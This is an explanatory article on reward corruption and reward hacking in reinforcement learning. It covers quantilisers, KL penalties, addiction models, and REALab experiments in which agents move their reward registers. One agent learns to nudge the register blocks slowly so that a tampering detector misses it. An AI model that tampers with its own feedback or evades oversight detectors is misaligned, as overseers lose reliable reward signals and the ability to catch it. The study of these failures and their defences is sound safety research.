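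For other problems, Everitt and colleagues define a more general quantiliser, which chooses among policies. It favours policies that get reward from many different states, because picking at random from the high-scoring policies would fail if many of them got their reward from the same corrupt state. Its bound is often weak, because an agent that has to travel between rewarding states spends little time in any of them. They offer it only as theory, since it has to estimate the value of every policy. They speculate that in the boat race, where circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, a quantiliser could accept a score about 20 per cent lower and choose from a large range of winning policies.

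### Why softmax and epsilon-greedy don't do the same job

Softmax and epsilon-greedy also choose at random, but among actions, and many actions can lead to the same state. In Everitt and colleagues' Example 24, one action leads to a good state and all the others to a corrupt one. Suppose there are 100 actions, the good state has an observed and a true reward of 0.9, and the corrupt state has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

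The 99 actions that lead to the corrupt state all look slightly better than the one that doesn't. Softmax therefore gives the good action a probability of at most 1 per cent, which it reaches only when the temperature is so high that every action is equally likely. Epsilon-greedy gives it ε/100, which is also at most 1 per cent. Neither method can average more than 0.009 in true reward, whatever its setting. A quantiliser with a threshold of 0.5 chooses equally between the two states that qualify, so it averages 0.45.

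This success depends on a low enough threshold and on what counts as one option. With a threshold of 0.95, only the corrupt state would qualify. Taylor's quantiliser would also fail if its base distribution made all 100 actions equally likely, because every action in the top half leads to the corrupt state. If designers described the shower as 99 separate states, one for each place to stand, Everitt and colleagues' version would nearly always choose one of them.

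### The KL penalty for language models

A language model can produce too many answers for anyone to list and rank. Designers usually limit its optimisation with a KL penalty instead. The reference policy π₀ is typically the model before this stage of training, and the KL divergence of the trained policy π from it is

KL = Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / π₀(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. If r(x) is the reward and β is the penalty weight, training tries to maximise

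Σ π(x) r(x) − β·KL

To find the best policy, define a candidate

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β ln( π\*(x)/π₀(x) ) + β ln Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

β ln Z − β·(KL divergence of π from π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π\*. π\* is the softmax formula with each answer weighted by its reference probability and β as the temperature.

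The reward appears only in the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight by ten. The table shows the best policy for three answers.

| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70% | 67.6% | 34.4% | under 0.01% |
| B | 2 | 29% | 31.0% | 38.8% | under 0.01% |
| C | 5 | 1% | 1.4% | 26.8% | over 99.99% |

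The last column also shows the result if β stays at 1 and the rewards are multiplied by ten. If C is a padded answer that the reward model overrates, the larger rewards remove nearly all of the protection that random choice provided.

Unlike a quantiliser, a KL penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a rare answer can become. A 1 per cent quantiliser can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion answer to one in 10 million at most, whatever its score. Under a KL penalty, that answer becomes as likely as a common one if its reward is higher by β ln(10⁹), or about 21β. With β = 0.1, a difference of 2.1 is enough.

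### What heavy-tailed errors do to the penalty

The tail of the reward distribution determines whether answers that rare have such high rewards. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. To prove that a KL penalty can fail completely, Kwa and colleagues raise the reference policy's total probability of answers with rewards above t to c/t, where c is a constant, and leave the policy otherwise unchanged.

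With c = 10, this adds about 10 or more to the average reward whatever t is, because the new policy gets a reward of at least t with probability 10/t. The KL divergence depends on how rare answers with such rewards were under the reference policy. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, with a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

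| t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model can achieve the same gain in reward with almost no penalty. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the model is no more useful than before. A larger c would add even more reward. The formula for the best policy also fails, because Z is infinite for every β and no best policy exists.

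Light-tailed errors can lead to a much better result. Suppose reward is usefulness plus an error, and under the reference policy the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference policy, the best policy raises both means to 1/β. With β = 0.5, the average reward is 4, of which 2 is usefulness and 2 is error. Halving β doubles both, so weakening the penalty keeps making the policy more useful, although its average usefulness is always half its average reward.

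This result requires the error to be independent of usefulness, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the reward is exactly right for very good and very bad answers but has large errors for middling ones. The errors average 0 at every level of usefulness and have light tails, yet the highest rewards go to middling answers with large positive errors.

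Quantilisers have the same weakness when f is very small. Kwa and colleagues also study choosing at random among answers with rewards above a threshold, which is what a quantiliser does. If the errors are independent of usefulness and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average usefulness of the chosen answers falls back to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. Taylor's cost bound still holds for any fixed f, but it weakens as f shrinks. In *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) similarly study the law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They prove that the severity of this effect depends on the tail of the difference between the goal and the measure, and that optimising the measure can harm the goal when the tail is long.

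Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model as well. The rewards mostly followed a bell curve, although the larger model's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that the larger model scored too highly. The highest-scoring one they found got about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary text. Using it 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35, so exploiting it would not be worthwhile.

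The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so rarer and larger errors may exist. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Earlier experiments had also found over-optimisation in small reward models, which light-tailed errors wouldn't cause if they were independent of usefulness. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depended on usefulness, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked so far.

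### What these limits cost

The safety of quantilisers and KL penalties depends on the behaviour they start from. If one in a thousand of the reference policy's actions is disastrous, up to one in ten of a 1 per cent quantiliser's actions could be disastrous too. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that for a model trained to imitate people, filtering may also favour riskier behaviour, because high-scoring actions are more likely to be those of very capable agents, including deceptive ones. It also argues that the gain is small for the computation required, since a 1 per cent quantiliser needs about 100 samples for each one it keeps, and using a bigger model might improve the results more.

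A quantiliser's limit on rare disasters also applies to rare successes. If a person would think of a brilliant solution once in a million attempts, a 1 per cent quantiliser finds it at most once in 10,000. An agent that only aims for a "good enough" score might reach it by building a second agent that maximises the score. MIRI points out that a quantiliser will seldom do this if its base distribution makes such a step very unlikely.

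Repeated choices are a more serious problem. If a 1 per cent quantiliser makes ten decisions, each action can be up to 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the whole sequence can be up to 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ times as likely. A harmful plan made of ten slightly unusual steps may then become common. To keep the total factor at 100, each decision could make an action at most about 1.58 times as likely, which means keeping the top 63 per cent of actions and optimising very little. Designers could quantilise whole plans instead, but the agent would then have to sample and judge complete plans before acting, and couldn't easily adapt to unexpected events. A KL penalty on whole answers avoids some of this, because the penalties for individual tokens add up.

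### Loosening the limit as trust grows

In theory, the agent should optimise harder as the reward becomes more trustworthy. In the earlier example with k = 0.05, the best guarantee came from keeping the top 10 per cent. If k were 0.0005, the top 1 per cent would be best. In Theorem 23, reducing the share of corrupt states from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the best threshold from 0.9 to 0.968. Everitt and colleagues leave open how an agent could adjust its own threshold while it acts.

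Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, express trust as the correlation ρ between observed and true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Their agent maximises its true reward in the worst case consistent with that correlation. This amounts to maximising observed reward minus a penalty with weight

√(1 − ρ²) / ρ

The weight is 1.73 when the correlation is 0.5, 0.48 when it is 0.9 and 0.14 when it is 0.99. The penalty uses chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, raising a one-in-a-billion chance to 1 per cent gave a KL divergence of 0.15, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. The penalty also compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, because one changed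 action can lead to a very different future. For example, a robot that turns into the shower once may stay there all day.

Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much true reward improves. Suppose a policy raises observed reward by two standard deviations and has a chi-squared divergence of 8. At a correlation of 0.9, the bound guarantees that true reward improves by about 0.93 standard deviations. At 0.5, it allows a loss of 0.73, so the policy might be worse than the reference. Their methods were designed to improve worst-case returns, and in five test environments they did better on this measure than an earlier method with a similar penalty. They also had higher average reward over a wide range of correlations.

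The correlation is measured on the reference policy's behaviour, so a high correlation reveals nothing about behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The theorem therefore applies only to policies that stay within what the reference policy sometimes does. More accurate value estimates don't remove this limit. Designers need independent checks of true reward on behaviour close to what the less restricted agent would do.

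How far designers can safely let the agent optimise depends on how many answers people check. If people inspect 300 answers from the reference policy and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). A 1 per cent quantiliser could therefore produce only harmful answers, while at most 10 per cent of a 10 per cent quantiliser's answers would be harmful. Designers could start with the 10 per cent quantiliser and inspect 300 of its answers. If those were all harmless too, its rate would probably be below 1 per cent, and narrowing the choice to the top 1 per cent could multiply that rate by ten at most. But the checks have to be independent of the reward's mistakes. If the reward model overrates long answers because it learned from people who prefer them, the same people would also approve padded answers when checking.

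## Experiments with small simulated agents

Wireheading gets its name from rats that would repeatedly stimulate their own brains. Olds and Milner reported in 1954 that electrically stimulating certain brain sites was enough to reinforce whatever an animal did to get it. According to Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, people and other animals would keep activating such electrodes even if it meant passing up many other rewards. People could also describe how the stimulation felt, and the most reinforcing kind was not always the most pleasant.

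Later experiments separated these two effects in rats. Altering the action of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, changed how strongly the rats sought a reward but not their facial expressions of pleasure. Those expressions did change when researchers altered opioid signals. A signal can therefore strengthen a behaviour without making it more enjoyable.

### A learning error that never reaches zero

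Dopamine cells fire in a burst when an animal gets a surprising reward, but not when a cue has already predicted it. The error term in Q-learning follows the same pattern, falling to 0 once the estimate is right. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built a model of addiction on this resemblance. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, so he assumed that the brain registers a positive error even when the animal fully expected the drug. Leaving out discounting, his formula is

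error = max( R + V′ − V + D, D )

V and V′ are the estimated values of the states before and after the drug. R is the drug's ordinary reward, and D is its direct effect on dopamine. The error cannot fall below D, so every dose raises V, however high V already is.

Redish set R to 1 and D to 0.025. The table uses those figures with a step size of 0.5, a V′ of 0 and a starting estimate of 1.

| Update | Ordinary reward of 1 | Ordinary reward of 1.025 | Drug (R = 1, D = 0.025) |
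|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0125 | 1.0125 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0188 | 1.0250 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0219 | 1.0375 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0250 | 13.5 |

The ordinary reward of 1.025 raises the estimate only to 1.025, and a reward of 1,000 would raise it only to 1,000. The drug's value grows without limit because the drug acts on the learning step itself, and even a tiny effect is enough if learning can never cancel it. For a Q-learning agent, the equivalent would be a fault in the update rule, which capping the reward would not fix.

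In Redish's simulations, the more often the agent had chosen the drug, the more likely it was to choose it again. But a large enough alternative reward could still outweigh the drug, because the drug's value was finite at any given moment. Raising the cost of a reward also made the agent choose it less often, but the drop was about half as steep for the drug as for natural rewards.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit, because the body compensates for repeated doses. He tried a version in which dopamine became 1 per cent less effective with each dose. The values then stayed finite, and the simulations otherwise behaved much as before.

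### What happened when researchers tested the model on rats

If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light. Psychologists call this blocking. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. Redish's model predicted that blocking would not occur with cocaine, because in the model cocaine always produces a prediction error.

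Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this prediction in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*. It failed because the rats showed blocking even with cocaine, as Redish acknowledges in his 2021 chapter.

A second test also went against Redish's model. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers that gave the same dose of cocaine, then removed one lever and lowered the dose from the other. Redish's model, in which every dose adds value, predicts that the remaining lever should become more attractive. If rats instead learn what dose to expect, that lever should become less attractive because it now gives less.

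Redish replies that most animals that take drugs never lose control of their drug use, so an average over all the rats could hide the few that do. Jaffe and colleagues tested this in 2014. All their rats showed blocking for food, and most showed it for nicotine. As the model predicts, the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not show blocking for it. The model may therefore describe a minority of animals, though the evidence for this comes from only one drug.

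How fixated an animal looks also depends on the test. In one common test, the animal must press a lever once for the first dose, twice for the second, four times for the third and so on, until a dose can require a thousand presses. Rats will press more times for cocaine than for the sweetener saccharine in this test. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory offered the same rats one lever for each, they reliably chose saccharine. Some rats in a later study did choose cocaine, and rats of this kind would also go through an electric shock to get it. Redish proposes that the two tests engage different decision-making systems in the brain, which value cocaine differently.

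*Rethinking computational models of addiction* makes the broader objection that models of this family may differ greatly from people's actual experience of addiction. This matters a great deal for treatment but less for artificial agents, because a programmer can build an agent that learns by exactly Redish's rule, and its values would then grow as the table shows.

### The snake and the drug seed

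In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir built on Redish's model in an experiment with the game Snake. The player steers a constantly moving snake around a grid. Each seed the snake eats makes it longer, and the game ends if it hits a wall or its own tail. Behzadan and colleagues added a second kind of seed, the "drug". A healthy seed gave a reward of 20 and lengthened the snake by 1, while a drug seed gave k times that reward and lengthened the snake by u.

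The grid was 8 by 8 and the snake started with a length of 4. The agent used Q-learning with a table, a discount rate of 0.9 and epsilon-greedy exploration that started at ε = 0.99. Behzadan and colleagues compared three settings, training 20 agents in each for up to 22,000 iterations and running 100 tests of each:

- k = 0 and u = 0, so that the drug seed did nothing
- k = 1.5 and u = 4
- k = 6 and u = 8

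The agents with worthless drug seeds earned clearly more reward than the others, even though the others' totals included the reward from drug seeds. Both groups with rewarding drug seeds settled at a mediocre level in about the time the first group took to reach its peak. They ate slightly more drug seeds than healthy ones, but the difference was not significant. This looks more like a failure to tell the two kinds of seed apart than a craving, and Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have got stuck on a balanced but inferior policy.

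They also derived two conditions for when addictive behaviour should emerge. With n as the width of the grid and L₀ as the starting length, these are

(k − 1) / γ > n² − L₀

k / u < 1

If the first holds, the extra reward from a drug seed outweighs everything the agent could still earn by filling the grid with healthy seeds. If the second holds, drug seeds lower the agent's total reward in the long run, because their extra reward doesn't make up for the space they use on the grid.

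| Setting | (k − 1) / γ | n² − L₀ | k / u |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.5, u = 4 | 0.56 | 60 | 0.375 |
| k = 6, u = 8 | 5.6 | 60 | 0.75 |

Behzadan and colleagues write that k = 6 and u = 8 satisfy both conditions, but only the second holds. The first fails by a factor of more than ten. Satisfying it would require k to be above 55, and the second condition would then require u to be above 55 too. A single drug seed would then lengthen the snake from 4 cells to at least 60 and leave it almost no room to move. The first condition is sufficient but not necessary, so addictive behaviour could still appear at k = 6, but the experiment doesn't test that condition.

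The cause of the lower scores is also unclear. A drug seed makes the snake longer, and a longer snake is more likely to crash, so the agents with rewarding drug seeds might have done worse because their game was harder rather than because they had an unhealthy attachment to the seeds. A setting in which the drug seed lengthened the snake but gave no reward would have separated these explanations, but the study didn't include one. It also raised k and u together, so the difference between the second and third settings can't be attributed to the reward alone.

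Short-sightedness may account for some of the rest. With γ = 0.9, a healthy seed that the snake will reach in 22 steps counts for only a tenth of its reward now. An agent could follow its discounted objective perfectly and still look addicted when judged by its undiscounted score.

The experiment also leaves out D, the term in Redish's model that made values grow without limit. A drug seed gives an ordinary reward of 30 or 120, which Q-learning can learn to predict. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a large immediate reward can trap a learner in a poor policy than it is that reinforcement learning agents get addicted in Redish's sense.

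Behzadan and colleagues suggest that better exploration could stop the agents from pursuing drug seeds, though it would require more training. That is plausible because exploration could lead the agent to avoid those seeds, which should give it a higher score in the long run. A perfect player could fill the grid with 60 healthy seeds for 1,200 points, whereas seven drug seeds and four healthy ones would fill it for 920.

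### A grid with one corrupt tile

In a gridworld that Everitt and colleagues built, exploration can't help in this way, because the wrong place also has the highest observed reward. One of the grid's 25 tiles is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four others are goal tiles with a reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles give 0.1. The agent can move in four directions or stay still, and nothing resets when it reaches a rewarding tile.

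Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The Q-learning agent explored with a constant ε of 0.1, and the softmax agent had a temperature of 2. The quantiliser was the version that picks a random state with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. The last row of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the average for an agent that picks evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

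| Agent | True reward, 1 goal tile | True reward, 2 goal tiles | True reward, 4 goal tiles | Observed reward, 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.924 |
| Softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 | 0.657 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 | 0.918 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 | 0.926 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 | 0.915 |
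| Even choice | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

The Q-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, even though it had a million steps, never stopped exploring, and had four goal tiles to find. It kept returning because every visit gave a reward of 1, more than the 0.9 from a goal tile.

Softmax did a little better, mostly because it explored more and so crossed the goal tiles more often. This exploration lowered its observed reward by about a quarter, and its true reward was still only 0.111 at best. This is roughly what one would expect from Example 24.

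With four goal tiles, Q-learning and the quantilisers earned almost the same observed reward. Judged by observed reward alone, Q-learning was slightly better than two of the three quantilisers, although those two earned about 80 times as much true reward.

The quantilisers' true reward also varied widely between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there permanently. With four goal tiles, the standard deviation was 0.32 to 0.39.

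With one goal tile, the quantilisers did much worse than they should have. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 all exclude the empty tiles and admit both the goal tile and the corrupt one, so all three agents should have been choosing from the same pair. An even choice between the two tiles would average 0.45, but the agents got 0.378, 0.133 and 0.049. The last figure is about what an agent would get if it reached the goal tile in five runs out of a hundred, which is far too few to be bad luck. The program that Everitt and colleagues ran therefore probably differed from the agent in their theorem, and their discussion of the results doesn't explain the low scores.

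Theorem 23 doesn't apply to this grid, because it requires high rewards to be plentiful and most tiles give a reward of 0.1. The results with two and four goal tiles still support the basic idea that random choice helps when good options outnumber bad ones.

### Putting the reward inside the world

The agent could walk onto the corrupt tile, but it couldn't alter the reward signal itself. Most simulators have this protection because the program delivers the reward from outside the simulated world. Researchers at DeepMind built a simulator without it, described in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The agent collects apples in a three-dimensional world where all feedback passes through physical objects that it can push, carry or throw.

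The main object of this kind is a register made of a base block and a movable block. The program records a reward by setting the distance between them, which the agent's learning algorithm then reads. For a reward of 1, the blocks should be 1 unit apart. If the agent pushes the movable block 50 units further away, the algorithm reads 51, but the program puts the block back at the next step. If the agent moves the base block instead, the error persists, because the program keeps placing the movable block relative to the base block's original position.

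Kumar and colleagues keep the true reward separate and use it only to evaluate the agent. They can therefore measure tampering directly, as the difference between the reward the program wrote and the reward the agent read.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this world to compare several neural-network agents in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. In the main task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the register was ever wrong by more than 10.

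A standard agent, which learned from the rewards it read off the register, tampered in 78 per cent of episodes. According to Kumar and colleagues, it went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. Its average true return was 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent that received the true reward directly. Nobody had programmed the standard agent to want a high reading or told it what the blocks were for. It learned to move them because doing so brought more observed reward than apples did.

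The false rewards also affected training. The standard agent's tampering rate varied by 20 percentage points between training runs, while the other agents' rates varied by less than 3. Uesato and colleagues believe this happened because the standard agent's returns were roughly 300 times as large as in the version without tampering.

### A detector that the agent learned to evade

One safeguard is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples. They subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and they ended the episode if that probability rose above one half.

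The detector caught every episode in which a previously unseen standard agent tampered. But an agent trained with the detector in place tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, slightly more than the agent with no detector. It had learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and nudge each one a little at a time. In 46 per cent of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off.

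The detector's perfect score measured how well it recognised the old way of tampering. Training then rewarded any way of tampering that the detector missed. The detector did reduce accidental tampering from 6 to 2 per cent in the agent that received the true reward directly, because that agent had nothing to gain by evading it.

### What approval and decoupling each prevented

Uesato and colleagues propose giving the agent an approval score for each action instead of a reward for what has just happened. The score already takes the action's long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to pick the action with the highest approval now, with γ = 0. It has no reason to walk across the room to a register to get higher scores later.

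This doesn't remove the agent's incentive to tamper when it can reach a register. The second part of the proposal, decoupling, is meant to address that. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one and asks for approval of the other, and the update applies only to the action it asked about. The agent asks about a different action in the same state, rather than about a different state as in Everitt and colleagues' theoretical version.

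To see why this helps, suppose the agent picks an apple half the time and moves a block the other half. Picking an apple has an approval of 1, while moving a block has an approval of 0 but adds 50 to the register's reading.

| Feedback is about | Average reading for picking an apple | Average reading for moving a block |
|---|---|---|
| The action the agent takes | 1 | 50 |
| A separately drawn action | 26 | 25 |

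In the first row, the increase from tampering is credited to moving the block, the action that caused it. In the second, the extra 50 appears half the time whichever action the agent asks about, so it adds 25 to both averages and the apple's average remains higher by the true difference of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average policy-gradient update is then the same as it would be without tampering.

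The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score in a given state. If moving the block raised only the score for moving blocks, the averages would be 1 for the apple and 25 for the block, and decoupling would fail. A personal assistant would be tampering in this way if it persuaded its user that one particular habit of its own was good. The guarantee also applies only to averages, so with readings that jump by 50, the agent would need something like 5,000 readings of each action to distinguish a lead of 1 from noise.

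Uesato and colleagues tested the idea with Q-learning and with policy gradients. They trained most agents for about 100 million steps and evaluated them over 5,000 episodes, averaging two training runs.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, no register | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
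| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

Most of the improvement came from approval without decoupling, which reduced tampering from 78 per cent to 26 or 18 per cent. Adding decoupling reduced it further, to 12 or 6 per cent. The agents that learned from plain approval collected apples as intended until their route happened to pass a register. They then picked it up or threw it, and sometimes went back to the apples.

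The 6 per cent for the decoupled policy-gradient agent is the same as for the agent with no register to gain from, so it probably reflects accidental collisions. Decoupling only removes the reward for disturbing the register, and doesn't teach an agent to protect it.

The Q-learning version needs an extra correction, because the agent asks about some actions more often than others and so updates their values more often. Without the correction, tampering rose from 12 to 19 per cent. Both versions gave the agent the same feedback, so to predict what an agent will learn to do, designers have to know how the algorithm uses the feedback as well as what the feedback is.

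The experiment's weakest point is that the approval came from a network that had already learned the task with access to the true reward. In practice, people would have to judge the long-term consequences of each action, and an agent that simply maximises their approval would inherit their mistakes.

Imitation is another way to avoid the problem. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that learned to copy demonstrated actions, which it also read from a register. It ignored the blocks and gathered apples, though it did somewhat worse than the policy it was copying. In theory it could have jammed the register to make the demonstrations trivial to copy, but the researchers did not see it do this.

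### What the numbers from toy worlds mean

The tampering rates in these experiments depend heavily on how the researchers set up the room. Kumar and colleagues list several conditions that make tampering more likely, and REALab has most of them. The register is in the same room as the apples, so an agent can disturb it while it works. A few pushes are enough to change the reading, and the effect can last for the rest of the episode and is much larger than anything the agent can get from the apples. If the researchers had put the blocks behind a wall, the approval agents would probably have tampered less, since they did so only when they came across a register. The 78 per cent rate is specific to this room and cannot be used to estimate the rate for a robot in a factory or a language model.

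Larger systems could be safer or less safe than the toy ones. Many keep the reward computation out of the agent's reach, as ordinary simulators do, and some learn only from data collected beforehand. But Kumar and colleagues point out that a more capable agent may choose among much bigger actions, such as giving an instruction to another program. If a single instruction sets off all twenty steps of the tampering plan in the earlier example, an epsilon-greedy agent's chance of carrying out the plan by accident rises from about 1 in 10³⁴ to 2 per cent.

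Toy worlds are useful for showing that a mechanism works at all. The standard agent in REALab interfered with its own feedback in most episodes, even though it used an ordinary learning algorithm with no plan and no idea of what a reward is. Before these experiments, that result could have been doubted. Researchers can also count such failures in toy worlds, because the builders know the true reward exactly, which designers of real systems usually don't.

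These experiments are also better at showing that a safeguard fails than that it works. A detector that an agent can evade with two blocks and some apples is unlikely to catch a more capable agent with more options. Decoupled approval passed its test, but the test covered only the kind of tampering that is possible with two blocks on a floor.

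## Experiments with several objectives at once

Most tasks have more than one objective. Designers usually give each objective its own reward and add the rewards, sometimes with weights. An agent that maximises the sum can neglect all but one objective, even if each reward is accurate on its own.

### How a sum leads to neglect

Suppose a household robot has ten hours to divide between cleaning and watering the plants. An hour of cleaning earns 3 and an hour of watering earns 1. If the robot cleans for c hours, its total is

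3c + (10 − c)

Each hour that the robot moves from watering to cleaning adds 2 to its total reward, whether the plants are thriving or dying. The best plan is therefore to clean for all ten hours, which earns 30, while an even split earns 20. Even if cleaning earned only 1.01 an hour, compared with 1 for watering, the robot would still never water the plants.

Now suppose the designers apply a logarithm to each objective's total before adding:

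ln(1 + 3c) + ln(1 + (10 − c))

The first hour of cleaning is now worth 1.39 and the tenth only 0.10, so the robot does better by switching to watering partway through.

| Reward for an hour of cleaning | Hours of cleaning, plain sum | Hours of cleaning, logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 300 | 10 | 5.5 |

With logarithms, raising the reward for cleaning from 3 to 300 makes the robot clean for only ten minutes longer.

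The designers have to apply the logarithm to each objective's total reward. If they apply it to each hour's reward instead, an hour of cleaning is worth ln 4 = 1.39 and an hour of watering is worth ln 2 = 0.69. The robot adds these up and again cleans for ten hours. To balance its objectives, an agent therefore has to keep track of how much reward it has already received for each one.

### Curves, thresholds and targets

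The logarithm is one of many concave transforms, curves that flatten as the total rises. In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) designed several that also give more weight to losses than to gains. The table shows their effect on a total x.

| Transform | Formula | x = −3 | x = −1 | x = 1 | x = 10 | x = 100 |
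|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | x | −3 | −1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| ELA | 1 − e^(−x) | −19.1 | −1.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SFELLA | ln(x + 1) for gains, 1 − e^(−x) for losses | −19.1 | −1.7 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| LELA | 1 − e^(−x) + x | −22.1 | −2.7 | 1.6 | 11.0 | 101.0 |

Under SFELLA, a gain of 100 on one objective can't make up for a loss of 3 on another. ELA goes further and treats a gain of 10 and a gain of 100 as almost the same. A fourth transform, SEBA, leaves the performance objective unchanged and squares any shortfall on the safety objective, so a shortfall of 3 becomes a penalty of 9.

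These transforms are soft versions of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst objective is least bad, regardless of the other objectives. When the worst objective is well below zero, it has most of the influence on the sum of the transformed totals, but the others still count.

A threshold works differently. The agent first compares its options by

min(safety, threshold)

and uses performance only to break ties. No amount of performance can then buy a breach of the threshold, but safety beyond the threshold counts for nothing, and the designers have to know where to set it.

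Homeostatic targets suit objectives that an agent can have too much of, such as food or warmth. A simple version subtracts a penalty proportional to |h − h\*|, where h is the current level and h\* is the target. With a target of 100 and a penalty of 10 per unit, the agent loses 150 at a level of either 85 or 115. Under a logarithm, more food always adds a little reward, but here it reduces the reward once the level is above the target.

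### Changing the scale of one reward

Smith and colleagues compared their transforms with a plain sum and a threshold method in four small grid worlds. In each, a performance objective rewards the agent for finishing quickly, and a safety objective gives it −1 for a side effect.

- In Breakable Bottles, the agent delivers two bottles from one end of a corridor to the other. If it carries both at once, it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on each tile between the ends. A dropped bottle breaks.
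- Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up what it drops.
- In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way. The quickest push leaves the box stuck in a corner.
- In Doors, the agent can take a long corridor or go through doors, which it should close behind it.

The researchers scored the agents by a third number, which represents the true reward and which the agents never received. It combines performance with penalties of 50 for each bottle left on the ground, 25 for each wall touching the box at the end, and 10 for leaving a door open.

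In Breakable Bottles, carrying both bottles at once saves about six steps on average, but the agent drops one about 27 per cent of the time. The true penalty for that risk is about 13.5, but the observed penalty is only 0.27, so the plain sum wrongly favours carrying both. SFELLA correctly favours the careful route. With performance totals of roughly 36 for the careful route and 42 for the careless one, the logarithm shrinks the gain from carelessness to 0.15, while the exponential raises the loss from 0.27 to 0.31, so the loss outweighs the gain.

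Smith and colleagues then multiplied the performance reward by factors from 0.01 to 100 and trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, repeating each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average true score during training.

| Task | Method | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | Plain sum | 6.0 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| | SFELLA | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
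| | Threshold | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Doors | Plain sum | 4.1 | 5.7 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| | SFELLA | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
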